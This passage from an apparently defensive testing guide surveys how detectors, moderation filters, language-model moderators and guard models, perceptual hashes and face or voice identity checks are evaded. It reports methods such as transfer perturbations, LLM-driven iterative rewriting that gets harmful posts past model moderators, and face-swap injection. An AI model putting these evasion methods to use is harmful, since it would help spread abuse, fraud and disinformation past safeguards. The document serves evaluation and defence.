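Before the attack, Hive performed far better than the research detectors, and it still caught most of the fakes after they were altered. It detected 92% of the difficult Chameleon fakes both before the attack and under the attack at full strength. But its accuracy on authentic photographs fell from 99% to 52%, meaning it wrongly flagged nearly half of the altered ones. The test used only about 100 authentic photographs, so the 52% is uncertain by about ten points either way, far too little to explain the drop. Hive confirmed the findings and began working with the researchers on improvements.

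In 2020 Carlini and Farid had to flip bits in almost 7% of the pixels to make their detector flag half of the authentic pictures as fake, but in only 1% to get half of the fakes through. They found this difference somewhat surprising. Mavali and colleagues suggest that perturbations tend to leave traces that resemble those of a generator, which would push any altered picture towards the "synthetic" label. That would make authentic pictures easier to get misclassified than fakes, the opposite of the 2020 result.

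The two experiments are not directly comparable. Carlini and Farid had full access to the detector and measured how small a change would suffice, whereas the Hive test used changes of a fixed size, prepared on other models. A white-box attack can move the score precisely in either direction. A transferred perturbation works only partly as intended, and the rest of it may act like patterned noise. If a detector treats such noise as a sign of synthesis, transfer attacks will cause false alarms more easily than evasion. This is a guess based on two detectors, so an operator has to measure both false alarms and evasion on its own detector.

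The harm depends on whether the detector misses fakes or flags genuine images. If a platform used a detector like Hive to find fake profile pictures, its catch rate would fall by 12 percentage points, which is unpleasant but tolerable. The problem would be much more serious for a newsroom. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of an air strike could perturb it slightly and circulate the copy. If an editor checked that copy, the detector would label it synthetic about half the time, compared with once in a hundred for the original. The copy could look identical to the original, and a fact-checker would find no forged content to point to.

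### Attacks on detectors nobody has seen

For most operators, the most important measurement is how well attacks transfer to a private detector, and the published evidence conflicts. Two series of contests have measured transfer directly by hiding some of the detectors from the attackers.

IPLab, a laboratory at the University of Catania, ran the AADD-2025 challenge ("Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors") with partners at a multimedia conference. Thirteen teams altered 1,403 synthetic images to try to make four detectors classify them as real. The teams could download two of the detectors, but the organisers kept the other two hidden. Each time an image fooled a detector, the team earned points equal to the image's SSIM, a measure of its similarity to the original with a maximum of 1, so the maximum total score was 5,612.

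The winning score was 2,740. A team that fooled only the two downloadable detectors, every time and with no visible change, would have scored 2,806. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that any attack transferred to the hidden detectors, and papers by the second- and third-placed teams show that theirs rarely did. *Team RoMa@ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) describes the third-placed entry, which fooled the downloadable detectors on about 98% of the pictures and the hidden ones on 3.2% and 3.9%. *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed entry. The best version of that team's attack succeeded 99.96% of the time on the downloadable detectors and 7.16% on the hidden ones, while the version they submitted succeeded 5.6% of the time on the hidden ones.

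The organisers' overview, *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025), credits the first two teams with superior transferability, even against vision transformers, a newer type of network that one of the hidden detectors used. That praise is hard to reconcile with the second team's success rates of 1.5% to 3.5% on that detector. The winners, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), may deserve it more. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, they altered each picture inside a diffusion model's compressed representation of it instead of changing pixels directly. They report 100% transfer, but only from one downloadable detector to the other, and give no figure for the hidden ones.

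The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the winners fooled the hidden detectors. Battiato and colleagues put the SSIM of the top three teams between 0.74 and 0.93, and the other two teams report values above 0.9, so the 0.74 must be the winners'. At that similarity, 2,740 points take about 3,700 successes. The known detectors can account for at most 2,806 of these, so the other 900 or so must have come from the hidden detectors, a success rate of about a third. The winners apparently achieved this transfer by accepting visible damage to the images.

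Both runner-up teams prepared for a hidden vision transformer by attacking a substitute with the same architecture, but this did not help. Seo and colleagues' substitute recognised only about 70% of the clean fakes, and adding it made their attack transfer worse. Göller and colleagues trained their own substitute, but the hidden detectors were trained on additional authentic photographs, and one of them used frequency components instead of colour values. A substitute has to behave like the target, not just share its architecture. Differences in behaviour probably also explain much of the gap between these results and those of Mavali and colleagues, whose detectors were all trained on output from the same generator.

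A detector's architecture still makes some difference to how well it resists attack. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks using fake images succeeded about 98% to 100% of the time against five detectors, but only about 40% of the time against a standard vision transformer. One of the five was also a transformer, though of a different design, so choosing a transformer does not guarantee resistance.

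Transfer attacks have improved since 2025. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) let language models choose and mix five kinds of perturbation for each picture, without querying the target. On the AADD-2025 pictures, with the common perturbation budget of 8/255, they report a substantial gain over earlier automated attacks on hidden transformer detectors.

The second contest gives stronger evidence. According to IPLab's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2026), teams received 1,600 synthetic pictures and two of the eight detectors. The organisers applied random compression and processing like that of social media to every entry before scoring it. The winning team, from the University of Salerno, scored 5,562. If a picture can earn at most one point per detector, as in 2025, the two released detectors could contribute no more than 3,200 points. The winners must therefore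 have fooled the six hidden detectors at least 2,362 times out of a possible 9,600, or about a quarter of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because altered pictures earn less than a full point. Only the top two teams scored above 3,200, so this level of transfer still took unusual skill.

In the 2026 edition of ImageCLEF, a long-running series of image-analysis contests, teams generated faces of given people and built detectors, and each team's fakes were tested against the detectors of the organisers and the other teams. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, attacked 12 detectors at once with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. They held out five other groups of public detectors to test privately whether the attack transferred.

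| Detectors | Share of the team's fakes that passed |
|---|---|
| 12 attacked directly | 83% to 100% |
| 5 public groups kept aside | 89% to 100% |
| The organisers' detectors | 90% |
| Other participants' detectors | 57.6% |

The team's own transfer test predicted the result against the organisers' detectors well but badly overestimated the result against the other participants' detectors. Kim and colleagues think the organisers' detectors probably shared architectures with the ones they had attacked. A platform that builds its own detector resembles the participants more than the organisers, so tests on downloaded detectors will tend to overstate its vulnerability. The 57.6% also includes any fakes that would have passed without a perturbation.

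Across these experiments, a single attempt to evade an unfamiliar detector succeeded between about 3% and nearly 60% of the time. Even a 3% success rate matters on a platform where an attacker can submit hundreds of pictures. At that rate, though, a single forged news photograph that has to pass one particular check would probably fail.

### Detectors that compare a picture with its reconstruction

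Reconstruction-based detectors have no trained classifier for an attacker to imitate, which might seem to protect them from adversarial examples. They use the autoencoder found in many diffusion models, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again. An autoencoder reproduces pictures from its own generator more accurately than it reproduces photographs. The detector therefore runs a suspect picture through the autoencoder and labels it synthetic if the result differs little from the original. An operator can cover a new generator without any training by adding that generator's autoencoder.

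In August 2026, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer showed in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can fool these detectors by using the gradients of the autoencoder that reconstructs the images. They used projected gradient descent to make fakes harder to reconstruct, either by moving the compressed code away from its original value or by increasing the reconstruction error directly. Both attacks target the reconstruction principle that the detectors share, so the same altered images worked against all three detectors tested, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. At a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the ROC AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below.

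Keeping the detector secret does little to protect it. The detector works best when it includes the autoencoder of the generator that made the fake, and the forger knows which generator that was. If the generator is public, the forger has white-box access to the most important part of the detector without having to obtain the detector itself. Attacks designed against one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used a different one.

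Demchenko and colleagues altered only the fakes, so their figures are closer to what a forger could achieve than figures from tests that also alter real pictures. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) helped the detectors slightly by disturbing the perturbation. Stronger compression cancelled the benefit because it also made it harder to tell real from fake among clean pictures.

The study used only 300 synthetic and 100 authentic pictures, and a forger who uses a proprietary generator may not have its autoencoder. The main experiments also ran RDD without one of its two components, the one that checks how well the diffusion model can restore the compressed code. In a further test on 100 pictures, that component became more reliable as the perturbation grew and offset part of the damage, mainly against the first of the two attacks. Nobody has yet shown whether one altered picture can fool both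 a reconstruction-based detector and a trained classifier at once. Demchenko and colleagues leave that to future work, and an operator who runs both kinds should test it before treating them as independent checks.

### How a test can mislead

A detector can look robust because the attack was weak. In the experiments of Mavali and colleagues on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 set, the Corvi detector kept a ROC AUC of at least 0.94 against perturbations from any single substitute model, and 0.985 against the query attack. The ensemble attack lowered it only to 0.846. A tester who stopped there would have recommended Corvi as the robust choice, but the diverse-input attack lowered its AUC to 0.144, and white-box tests confirmed that it was not unusually robust. A claim that a detector resists transfer attacks therefore has to be tested with several substitute models and the best current attack, and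 tested again when someone publishes a better one.

Public test sets such as *RAID* (2025), a benchmark dataset for adversarial tests of image detectors, make it easy to compare products. But any fixed set of altered pictures contains attacks that someone prepared before seeing the detector under test. A good result shows that the detector resists some transfer attacks, but not that it would resist an attacker who adapts to it. A vendor could also train its detector on the set.

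The choice of threshold can be just as misleading, as Kim and colleagues found with their ImageCLEF detector. They combined two detectors and flagged a picture if either gave it a score above 0.5. To catch more fakes, they added a second rule that flagged a picture if both scores were above 0.04. On their calibration set, this rule caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes but wrongly flagged an additional 19.6% of the authentic pictures. The raw counts, 825 more fakes caught and 392 more false alarms, looked like a clear gain because the set held 5,000 fakes and only 2,000 authentic pictures. In the contest, without any attack, the detector recognised 99.4% of the organisers' fakes but labelled only 43% and 57% of two sets of authentic pictures correctly.

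A tester can avoid this trap by reporting the ROC AUC along with each of the two error rates at the threshold the pipeline uses. If an attacked detector's ROC AUC is still high, a new threshold may restore much of its accuracy, but at a ROC AUC of 0.113 no threshold will help.

Testing a detector with attacks that ignore file processing can overstate or understate its vulnerability. Carlini and Farid's first attack made such small changes that saving the picture as a PNG file rounded them away. A test that passes pictures to the detector in memory would have counted those attacks as successes, though no attacker could have uploaded them. A tester can also underestimate the threat by compressing ordinary adversarial examples, seeing them fail and concluding that the platform's processing is a defence. A serious attacker accounts for the processing when designing the attack, as Kim and colleagues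 did by simulating JPEG compression at every step. The Salerno team's pictures fooled hidden detectors even after processing that the team could not predict exactly.

A test should also include the way the detector prepares an image. Kim and colleagues found that their perturbations were less effective when a detector cropped the face before classifying it, and that within their small budget they could not fool it on both the full image and the crop. The loss ranged from slight to sharp, depending on the detector. An operator whose pipeline crops faces should test with attacks that target the crop, because that is the image the detector receives.

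## Testing moderation filters and the matching of known images

Platforms screen uploads with moderation filters and matching systems. A moderation filter is a classifier that labels content that may be new, such as a recently coined insult or a photograph taken an hour ago. A matching system compares each upload with a list of files that people have already judged, such as known pictures of child abuse or a film studio's catalogue. Testers can usually check either system's decision by looking at the post, even after an attack has altered it.

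### How text differs from pixels

An attack on an image can change every colour value by a small amount, such as 8/255, without changing what the picture shows. Words cannot be changed by such small amounts, and replacing a single word can reverse what a sentence asserts. Gradients are also less useful for text, because following them usually leads to a point that does not correspond to any word.

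A text attack therefore needs a budget based on meaning. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that check claims against evidence. They counted a rewritten claim as a success only if the system mislabelled it, its measured similarity to the original stayed above a threshold, it made the same core assertion, and it was coherent.

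A budget that only requires a text to keep its meaning leaves the attacker a lot of room. Readers understand misspelt insults, euphemisms and restructured sentences, so a filter has to recognise them too. Such a budget also makes the results harder to trust, because nobody can measure preserved meaning as exactly as a change in a colour value.

### Perspective and the early toxicity filters

Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 to score how likely a comment was to make people leave a discussion. They had trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. On 24 February, for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample phrases from Perspective's website and misspelt the insulting words or split them with punctuation or spaces. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

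Random misspellings worked less reliably, so an attacker had to try variants and check each one's score. But an edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so the attacker could collect successful edits and reuse them.

Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the same nine phrases, turning most of the insults into denials. The scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Nine hand-picked phrases can't show how often Perspective failed, but they suggest that its scores depended more on insulting words than on the meaning of the sentence.

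The same weakness hurt people who were not attacking anything. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled "toxic". Those labels were mostly right in context, but the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity, so someone who mentioned their own religion could get a high toxicity score.

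Accounts differ on how much Perspective later improved. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* reports that it had improved "in leaps and bounds" by 2020. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which studies the negation problem, reports that a check at the start of the project found no significant improvement since the 2017 attack. Both may be right if Google reduced the bias against identity terms but did little to reduce the sensitivity to deliberate edits. Google advised developers against using the models for automated moderation because they made too many errors.

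### Disinformation classifiers under a query limit

Misspellings are less useful for attacking a filter for false claims, because a claim full of typing errors is unlikely to persuade readers. Language models have made it easy to rewrite whole sentences instead, and recent tests measure how well this works for an attacker who can submit only a few versions.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) introduced an attack named TREPAT and tested it under various query limits. TREPAT clearly beat older methods at 10 to 100 queries per text, which the paper describes as the range of typical daily limits on social media. Methods designed for unlimited querying needed about 250 queries to outperform it. Human annotators judged that TREPAT's rewrites preserved meaning better than those of the older methods in 64% to 75% of the cases they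 decided, depending on the task. This comparison does not show how often TREPAT's rewrites kept the original meaning, and the annotators agreed with each other on meaning only 75% of the time.

Bethany and colleagues restricted their attacker more, allowing it ten queries per claim and showing it only whether the system labeled the claim true or false. One language model rewrote the claim, and another analyzed the failed attempts and revised the first model's instructions. On pipelines built around modern language models, the attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims. Older attacks that swap words or characters succeeded on at most 3.9%, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks need probabilities that the target does not provide, so the researchers had to prepare those attacks on substitute models.

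An older pipeline failed on 97% of claims. It searched for evidence by matching words, so rewording a claim could probably break the search before the system had compared the claim with any evidence. Learning from the target's answers helped the attacker most against the hardest targets, adding about ten percentage points on one of them. Without that feedback, the rewriting model still evaded the modern systems 15% to 36% of the time. A query limit will therefore slow this kind of attacker, but much of the attack's success comes from the first good paraphrase.

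### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now give posts to a general-purpose language model with instructions on what to block. The largest recent test of repeated evasion is *EvoHarmBench* (2026), by Jian, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 5,002 posts that moderation on Chinese platforms had missed and users later reported. The posts covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures users elsewhere.

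The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups of similar content and evolved one rewriting strategy per group. In each of 12 rounds, one model rewrote the group's posts, the moderator judged them, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the harmful meaning a reader would still recognise. A reflection step used this feedback to propose a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator passed it and its meaning score was at least 0.5.

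| Moderator | Missed as originally posted | Evaded after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Every post in the set had already fooled some filter, so the column of original posts doesn't give a miss rate for harmful posts in general. The difference between the columns is more informative. In one group of gambling advertisements, the moderators caught every original post but missed 86% after the rewriting. An operator who tested only with the original posts would have concluded that the moderators could handle that group. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, at 62.5% on average, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%.

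Automatic scoring of meaning could have inflated the results, so people checked a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation. They judged that 84% of the rewrites the scoring had counted as successes were still harmful, as were 77% of those it had rejected. The scoring therefore made errors in both directions, and the paper's figure is probably too low.

The test also favoured the attacker because the moderator returned a short reason for each decision, which the reflection step used. Few platforms give spammers such detailed reasons for rejecting a post. The result also depended heavily on the rewriting model, which must be capable and comply with the request. Against Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 73.0%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% that Gemini missed with no rewriting. GPT-5.5 reached 12.3% because it mostly refused or produced harmless text.

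Rewrites developed against one moderator evaded another 49% to 55% of the time. The second moderator would have missed about a third of the original posts anyway, so the rewrites raised evasion by 14 to 21 percentage points, less than the full rates that Jian and colleagues present as substantial transfer. The increase is still large enough to matter to a platform that keeps its moderator's identity secret.

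The test contained no harmless posts, so nobody knows how many of them these moderators would have blocked. At least one of the instructions told the model to let a post through when the evidence was weak. With a stricter instruction, the model might catch many of the rewrites but also block many harmless posts. Anyone who repeats this test should run harmless posts through the same instructions and report both error rates. The posts were also all in Chinese, which offers unusually many ways to disguise a word by sound or by the shape of a character.

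### Filters for harmful images

Simple edits get some kinds of images past a filter more often than others. After comparing three commercial services, Alecci and colleagues tested OpenAI's service alone on a wider range of images. Inverting the colours had changed 8% of its "unsafe" verdicts on pornography to "safe" in the comparison. In the wider test, it changed 21% on a set of hateful memes and 35% on a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm images. Within the mixed set, self-harm images got past the filter most often and violent ones least. Readers could therefore miss a serious gap in one category if a vendor reports only a single robustness figure for "unsafe images".

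The study counted only images that the service had flagged before the edit. OpenAI's service had flagged 91% of the pornographic set, but 23% of the mixed set and 12% of the memes, both of which include harmless images. Perhaps many of the flagged images in the mixed and meme sets scored just above the threshold, so a small change in score was enough to bring them below it. An operator with access to the scores can check this by plotting them before testing any edits.

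The ranking of vendors depends partly on the thresholds the researchers chose. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any warning label, but for Google they required a likelihood of "likely" or higher. Colour inversion had a 44% success rate against Amazon's filter, even though an image had to lose every label to escape it.

Inducing false positives on image filters has so far required much more knowledge of the target. Shi and colleagues tested four guard models with harmless pictures and realistic requests that the attacker could not see in advance. Earlier methods tuned the picture to a fixed set of sample requests, and one of them succeeded 96.5% of the time with those requests but 68.7% with new ones. Shi and colleagues instead altered the harmless picture so that the guard model's internal representation of it moved towards those of many different unsafe pictures, which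 made the accompanying text matter less. With full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the guard models flagged 76% to 86% of their attempts.

The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. When the reference pictures all showed violent crime, or all showed sex-related crime, Meta's Llama Guard assigned about 80% of the harmless pictures to that category. JPEG compression gave little protection, lowering the attack's success rate from 78% to 71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

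The same pictures almost never worked on a guard model other than the one they were prepared for, with success rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. Shi and colleagues regard this as an advantage for an attacker who wants to disrupt a rival's service and not their own, and they did not try to improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues did try, and their evasion attacks transferred between models. A platform that runs a public guard model unchanged is therefore vulnerable, while a platform with a private one has some protection against the attack in this form.

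### Matching uploads against known files

Matching systems don't have to judge an image's content, because people have already judged every file on the list of known images. They compare images using a perceptual hash, a short code computed so that similar images get similar codes. An ordinary checksum would be too strict. It changes completely if a single pixel changes, so even resaving a picture would prevent a match.

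Software compares two hashes by measuring the distance between them. For hashes made of bits, this is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match if an upload's hash is within that distance of any hash on the list.

Three hashes appear in most of the published tests. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ summarise the picture by fixed rules. Apple's NeuralHash extracts features with a neural network and then turns them into bits, and the network exposes it to the gradient attacks that work on classifiers.

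A matching system can miss an altered copy of a listed image or match a harmless image to an entry on the list. A false match can happen by accident, or because someone has constructed a harmless picture whose hash is close to that of a listed image.

### What a looser threshold costs

Suppose a platform receives 10 million pictures a day and compares each with a list of 1 million hashes of 64 bits. That makes 10 trillion comparisons a day. If the bits of unrelated pictures agree no more often than coin flips, the chance that two of them lie within distance t is:

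P(t) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)] / 2⁶⁴

Here C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 64 bits differ. The expected number of false matches is 10 trillion times P(t). Suppose also that 1,000 of the day's uploads are copies of listed images, and that resizing and compression flip each bit of their hashes with 10% probability.

| Distance threshold | Listed copies missed, of 1,000 | Harmless pictures flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
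|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 780 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| 6 | 461 | about 45 | 92% |
| 8 | 187 | about 2,800 | 23% |
| 10 | 52 | about 99,000 | 1% |
| 12 | 10 | about 2 million | 0.05% |

Moving the threshold from 4 to 6 catches 319 more copies and adds about 45 false flags, which most platforms would accept. Moving it from 8 to 10 catches only 135 more copies and adds about 96,000 false flags. If each reviewer checked 300 items a day, the platform would need more than 330 reviewers to check them all.

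Longer hashes make the trade-off much easier, because unrelated pictures then rarely come close by chance. The coin-flip assumption still underestimates accidental matches, because real pictures share layouts, such as a face in the middle or a bright sky at the top. These matches also tend to cluster around certain entries in the list. An operator can measure the true rate by comparing a few million of its own harmless pictures with the list and counting the matches at each threshold.

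The 10% figure describes ordinary processing by people who are not trying to hide anything. An attacker who targets the hash can move a copy's hash much further from the original's, so catching the copy would require a threshold in the bottom rows of the table or beyond them.

### Findings on NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested how well perceptual hashing on users' own devices would withstand such an attacker. Their black-box attack altered more than 99.9% of images enough to escape matching while preserving what they showed. The altered versions also differed from one another, so adding some of them to the list would not have caught the rest. A threshold wide enough to make the attack harder would probably have flagged more than a billion harmless images a day. That many false flags would require a service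 carrying billions of images daily, which is about the scale of encrypted messaging, where legislators most want such scanning.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, found that NeuralHash was "in no way robust" against evasion, even when the attacker did not use gradients. With gradients, an attacker could control a picture's hash almost at will. They warn that a government or organisation controlling the scanning system could spread manipulated images on social media and have the people who downloaded them flagged. They also argue that any neural hash on a user's device has this weakness, because the owner can study the network stored there. A platform that computes hashes on its own servers does not give users that access.

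*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about evasion. It found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were notably robust to black-box attacks and also resisted hash inversion, in which someone tries to rebuild a recognisable picture from its hash. This matters because a list of hashes would be dangerous if anyone could turn it back into images of abuse.

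These findings are less contradictory than they sound, because whether a hash counts as robust depends on the distance threshold, the number of attempts the attacker gets, and how much visible damage a successful attack may cause. A test that counts visibly damaged copies as failed attacks can make a hash look safer than it is, since people who trade illegal pictures may not mind the damage. The 2024 result is reassuring about casual evasion on a server, but it does not resolve the objection about neural hashes on phones, because a black-box attack does not use the access that a phone's owner has.

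### What became of Apple's plan

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would use NeuralHash to compare photographs with known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud. It planned to let staff review an account only after about 30 matches, and to run a second check on its servers with a different, secret hash. The 30-match threshold would have protected users well against accidental matches, which are rare and scattered. It would have protected them less against planted pictures, since an attacker who can plant one can plant 30. The secret hash was better protection against planted pictures because an attacker can't easily tune a picture to match a hash they have never seen.

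Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected, and Apple postponed the plan that September. In December 2022 it dropped the plan and focused instead on a feature that warns children about nude pictures in messages. Apple later said that scanning everyone's private photographs would create new openings for data thieves and invite demands for wider surveillance. Its withdrawal is therefore little evidence about whether hash matching works on a company's servers, where platforms had already been using it for years.

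### Who pays for each kind of error

When a matching system misses an image of abuse, the picture keeps circulating and the person in it suffers again. A false match harms a specific user, who may lose their account. Because companies in the United States must report apparent child abuse material that they find, that user may also face a police inquiry.

The harm from these errors depends heavily on whether a person reviews the matches. A reviewer who opens a flagged picture and finds a dog can dismiss the match within seconds, and the main harms are wasted staff time and some loss of privacy. If the system closes accounts or files reports without human review, every false match leads to a false accusation. Automated appeals like those Constantin describes at Meta would be little help to someone accused this way.

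A platform can reduce the conflict by using two thresholds. In the example above, it could automatically block uploads at a distance of 6 or less and send those at 7 or 8 to reviewers. It would need ten reviewers to check about 3,000 pictures a day, about 270 of which would be real copies. A person should also check the automatic matches before anyone reports a user, since there are fewer than 600 of them.

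Copyright matching uses the same kind of comparison for a less serious purpose. YouTube's Content ID checks uploads against reference files from rights holders, who can block a matching video or take its advertising income. With a wrong match, the uploader loses money or views, though a successful dispute can undo much of the damage. Even a correct match doesn't always mean infringement, because the uploader may have a licence or be quoting a few seconds in a review. An attacker can exploit this without an adversarial example by registering someone else's recording as their own. The system then accurately finds every copy but credits the wrong person. Testing the hash would never reveal that fraud, so the operator also has to check who submits reference files.

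## Testing face and voice checks used to confirm identity

A bank that lets customers open accounts on their phones relies on two classifiers, one that checks for a live face and one that compares the face with the photo on the identity card. An impostor can attack either classifier or the steps before and after the two checks.

### The steps of a remote check

The app captures a photograph of the document and a short selfie video of the applicant. A liveness detector, or anti-spoofing classifier, then judges whether the video shows a live person or a fake such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. Passive detectors use only the video frames, while active ones also require an action from the applicant, such as turning their head. Next, a face comparison network converts the selfie and the document photograph into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Finally, a rule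 combines the results and opens the account, refuses it or sends the case to an employee. A telephone check follows the same steps but uses a voice anti-spoofing classifier and a stored recording of the customer.

| Step | What does the checking | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Software that looks for a genuine camera and an unmodified phone | A program that imitates a camera |
| Liveness | Liveness detector or voice anti-spoofing classifier | A mask, a real-time face swap, a cloned voice, an adversarial perturbation |
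| Comparison | Face comparison or speaker verification network | Any good likeness of the victim, or a perturbation |
| Decision | Thresholds and sometimes an employee | Repeated attempts under many names |

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how a single attack can pass both the liveness detector and the face comparison. An impostor obtains the victim's document and gives its photograph to face-swapping software, which generates live video with the victim's features and the impostor's movements. The video passes the comparison because it resembles the photograph, and it passes the liveness check because the software can reproduce any movement the app asks the impostor to make. Since both classifiers may be working as designed, the paper adds a separate deepfake detector.

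### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed past it

An impostor can put a fake in front of a genuine camera, which is a presentation attack, or replace the camera's output with a prepared or computer-generated stream, which is an injection attack. Injection can be done through a virtual camera, a program that appears to the app as a real camera. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* summarises a talk in which Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, said that attackers bypass the camera because the best liveness detectors easily recognise a fake shown on a screen.

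An attacker can add an adversarial perturbation to either kind of fake, but injection makes it much easier. A change of 8/255 printed on paper has to survive the printer, the lighting and the lens, while the same change in an injected stream has to survive little more than video compression. Blocking injection therefore also blocks the easiest way to deliver adversarial examples.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, is the classic demonstration in front of a real camera. The researchers wore eyeglass frames printed with a colour pattern they had computed. With full knowledge of the face recognition network, they could stop it from recognising the wearer or make it misidentify the wearer as someone else. One researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures. But the network only had to choose from a fixed list of people, and no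 liveness detector examined the wearer, so a bank's identity check would have been a harder target.

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He wanted digital certificates, which let the holder sign documents with legal effect. He allegedly held forged documents under a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of real ones, which is a presentation attack. He also used software to change his face during live video checks, until a brief glitch showed his real one. Such software usually sends its picture through a virtual camera, so this was probably an injection attack.

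Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes a man who got past ABN AMRO's selfie check with doctored still images of his own face. He had collected identity documents from social media and from people who answered his advertisement for a flat. In June, an Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47 and adds that criminals used some of them for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff.

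Fraudsters in these cases used forged identity papers, altered selfies and live face swaps. Adversarial perturbations against these checks have so far appeared only in research, so a tester should start with face swaps.

### Testing against live face swaps

Many commercial systems ask users for random gestures because face-swapping software may fail on some of them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) notes that designers often choose the gestures by intuition. It tested a passive detector combined with short random sequences of gestures, such as turning the head, changing expression and covering part of the face, in 108 live sessions with genuine users and with current face-swapping software. Some gestures improved detection, while others added little or nothing. The study also tested whether the time a user takes to complete a gesture helps expose an attack. Timing could help if the software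 delays or garbles the movement, but a slow connection or a stiff neck would also increase the time.

The study is a proof of concept, and its 108 sessions were divided among genuine users, attackers and several kinds of gesture, so each group was small. An operator running its own test can calculate beforehand how many attacks it needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 7% of attacks succeed, it would need to run 42 attacks and stop them all. To show that fewer than 1% succeed, it would need to stop all of 299. Each type of attack needs its own test of this size, because a system that stops printed photographs may still accept face swaps.

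The phone's motion sensors could provide evidence that isn't in the video. A phone held at arm's length for a selfie moves slightly, but an attacker who feeds in a video stream may have left the phone on a desk. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) compares 15 methods of analysing these movements, some for spotting fakes and others for recognising the user. Its tests used controlled stand-ins for attacks, which, according to the paper, are not a full test of injection. An attacker who controls the phone might also forge the sensor readings, so the signal is best used alongside the other checks.

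### Adversarial attacks on voice checks

ASVspoof is a series of research challenges on detecting fake speech, and its fifth edition was the first to include adversarial attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers built it from audiobook recordings by more than 4,000 speakers, made on many kinds of equipment. Contributors cloned voices with speech synthesis and voice conversion, tested the clones on substitute classifiers, and tuned their methods to fool them. For seven of the 16 attacks in the final test, the fakes also passed through one or both of two adversarial filters: Malafide, which targets the anti-spoofing classifier, and Malacopula, which targets the speaker comparison. These were transfer attacks, because nobody knew the contestants' systems in advance.

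The results use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of authentic recordings a classifier rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. Two baseline classifiers that had been effective in earlier editions had error rates of 29% and 36%. The best contestant limited to the official training data achieved 8.6%, and the best one allowed to use outside data and pretrained speech models achieved 2.6%.

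These figures pool all 16 attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of the adversarial filters, though one comparison gives a hint. The organisers' speaker comparison system had an equal error rate of 5% when impostors used their own voices, and every attack raised that rate substantially. The least effective attack was a voice conversion system called DiffVC, which became more effective when its output was passed through Malacopula.

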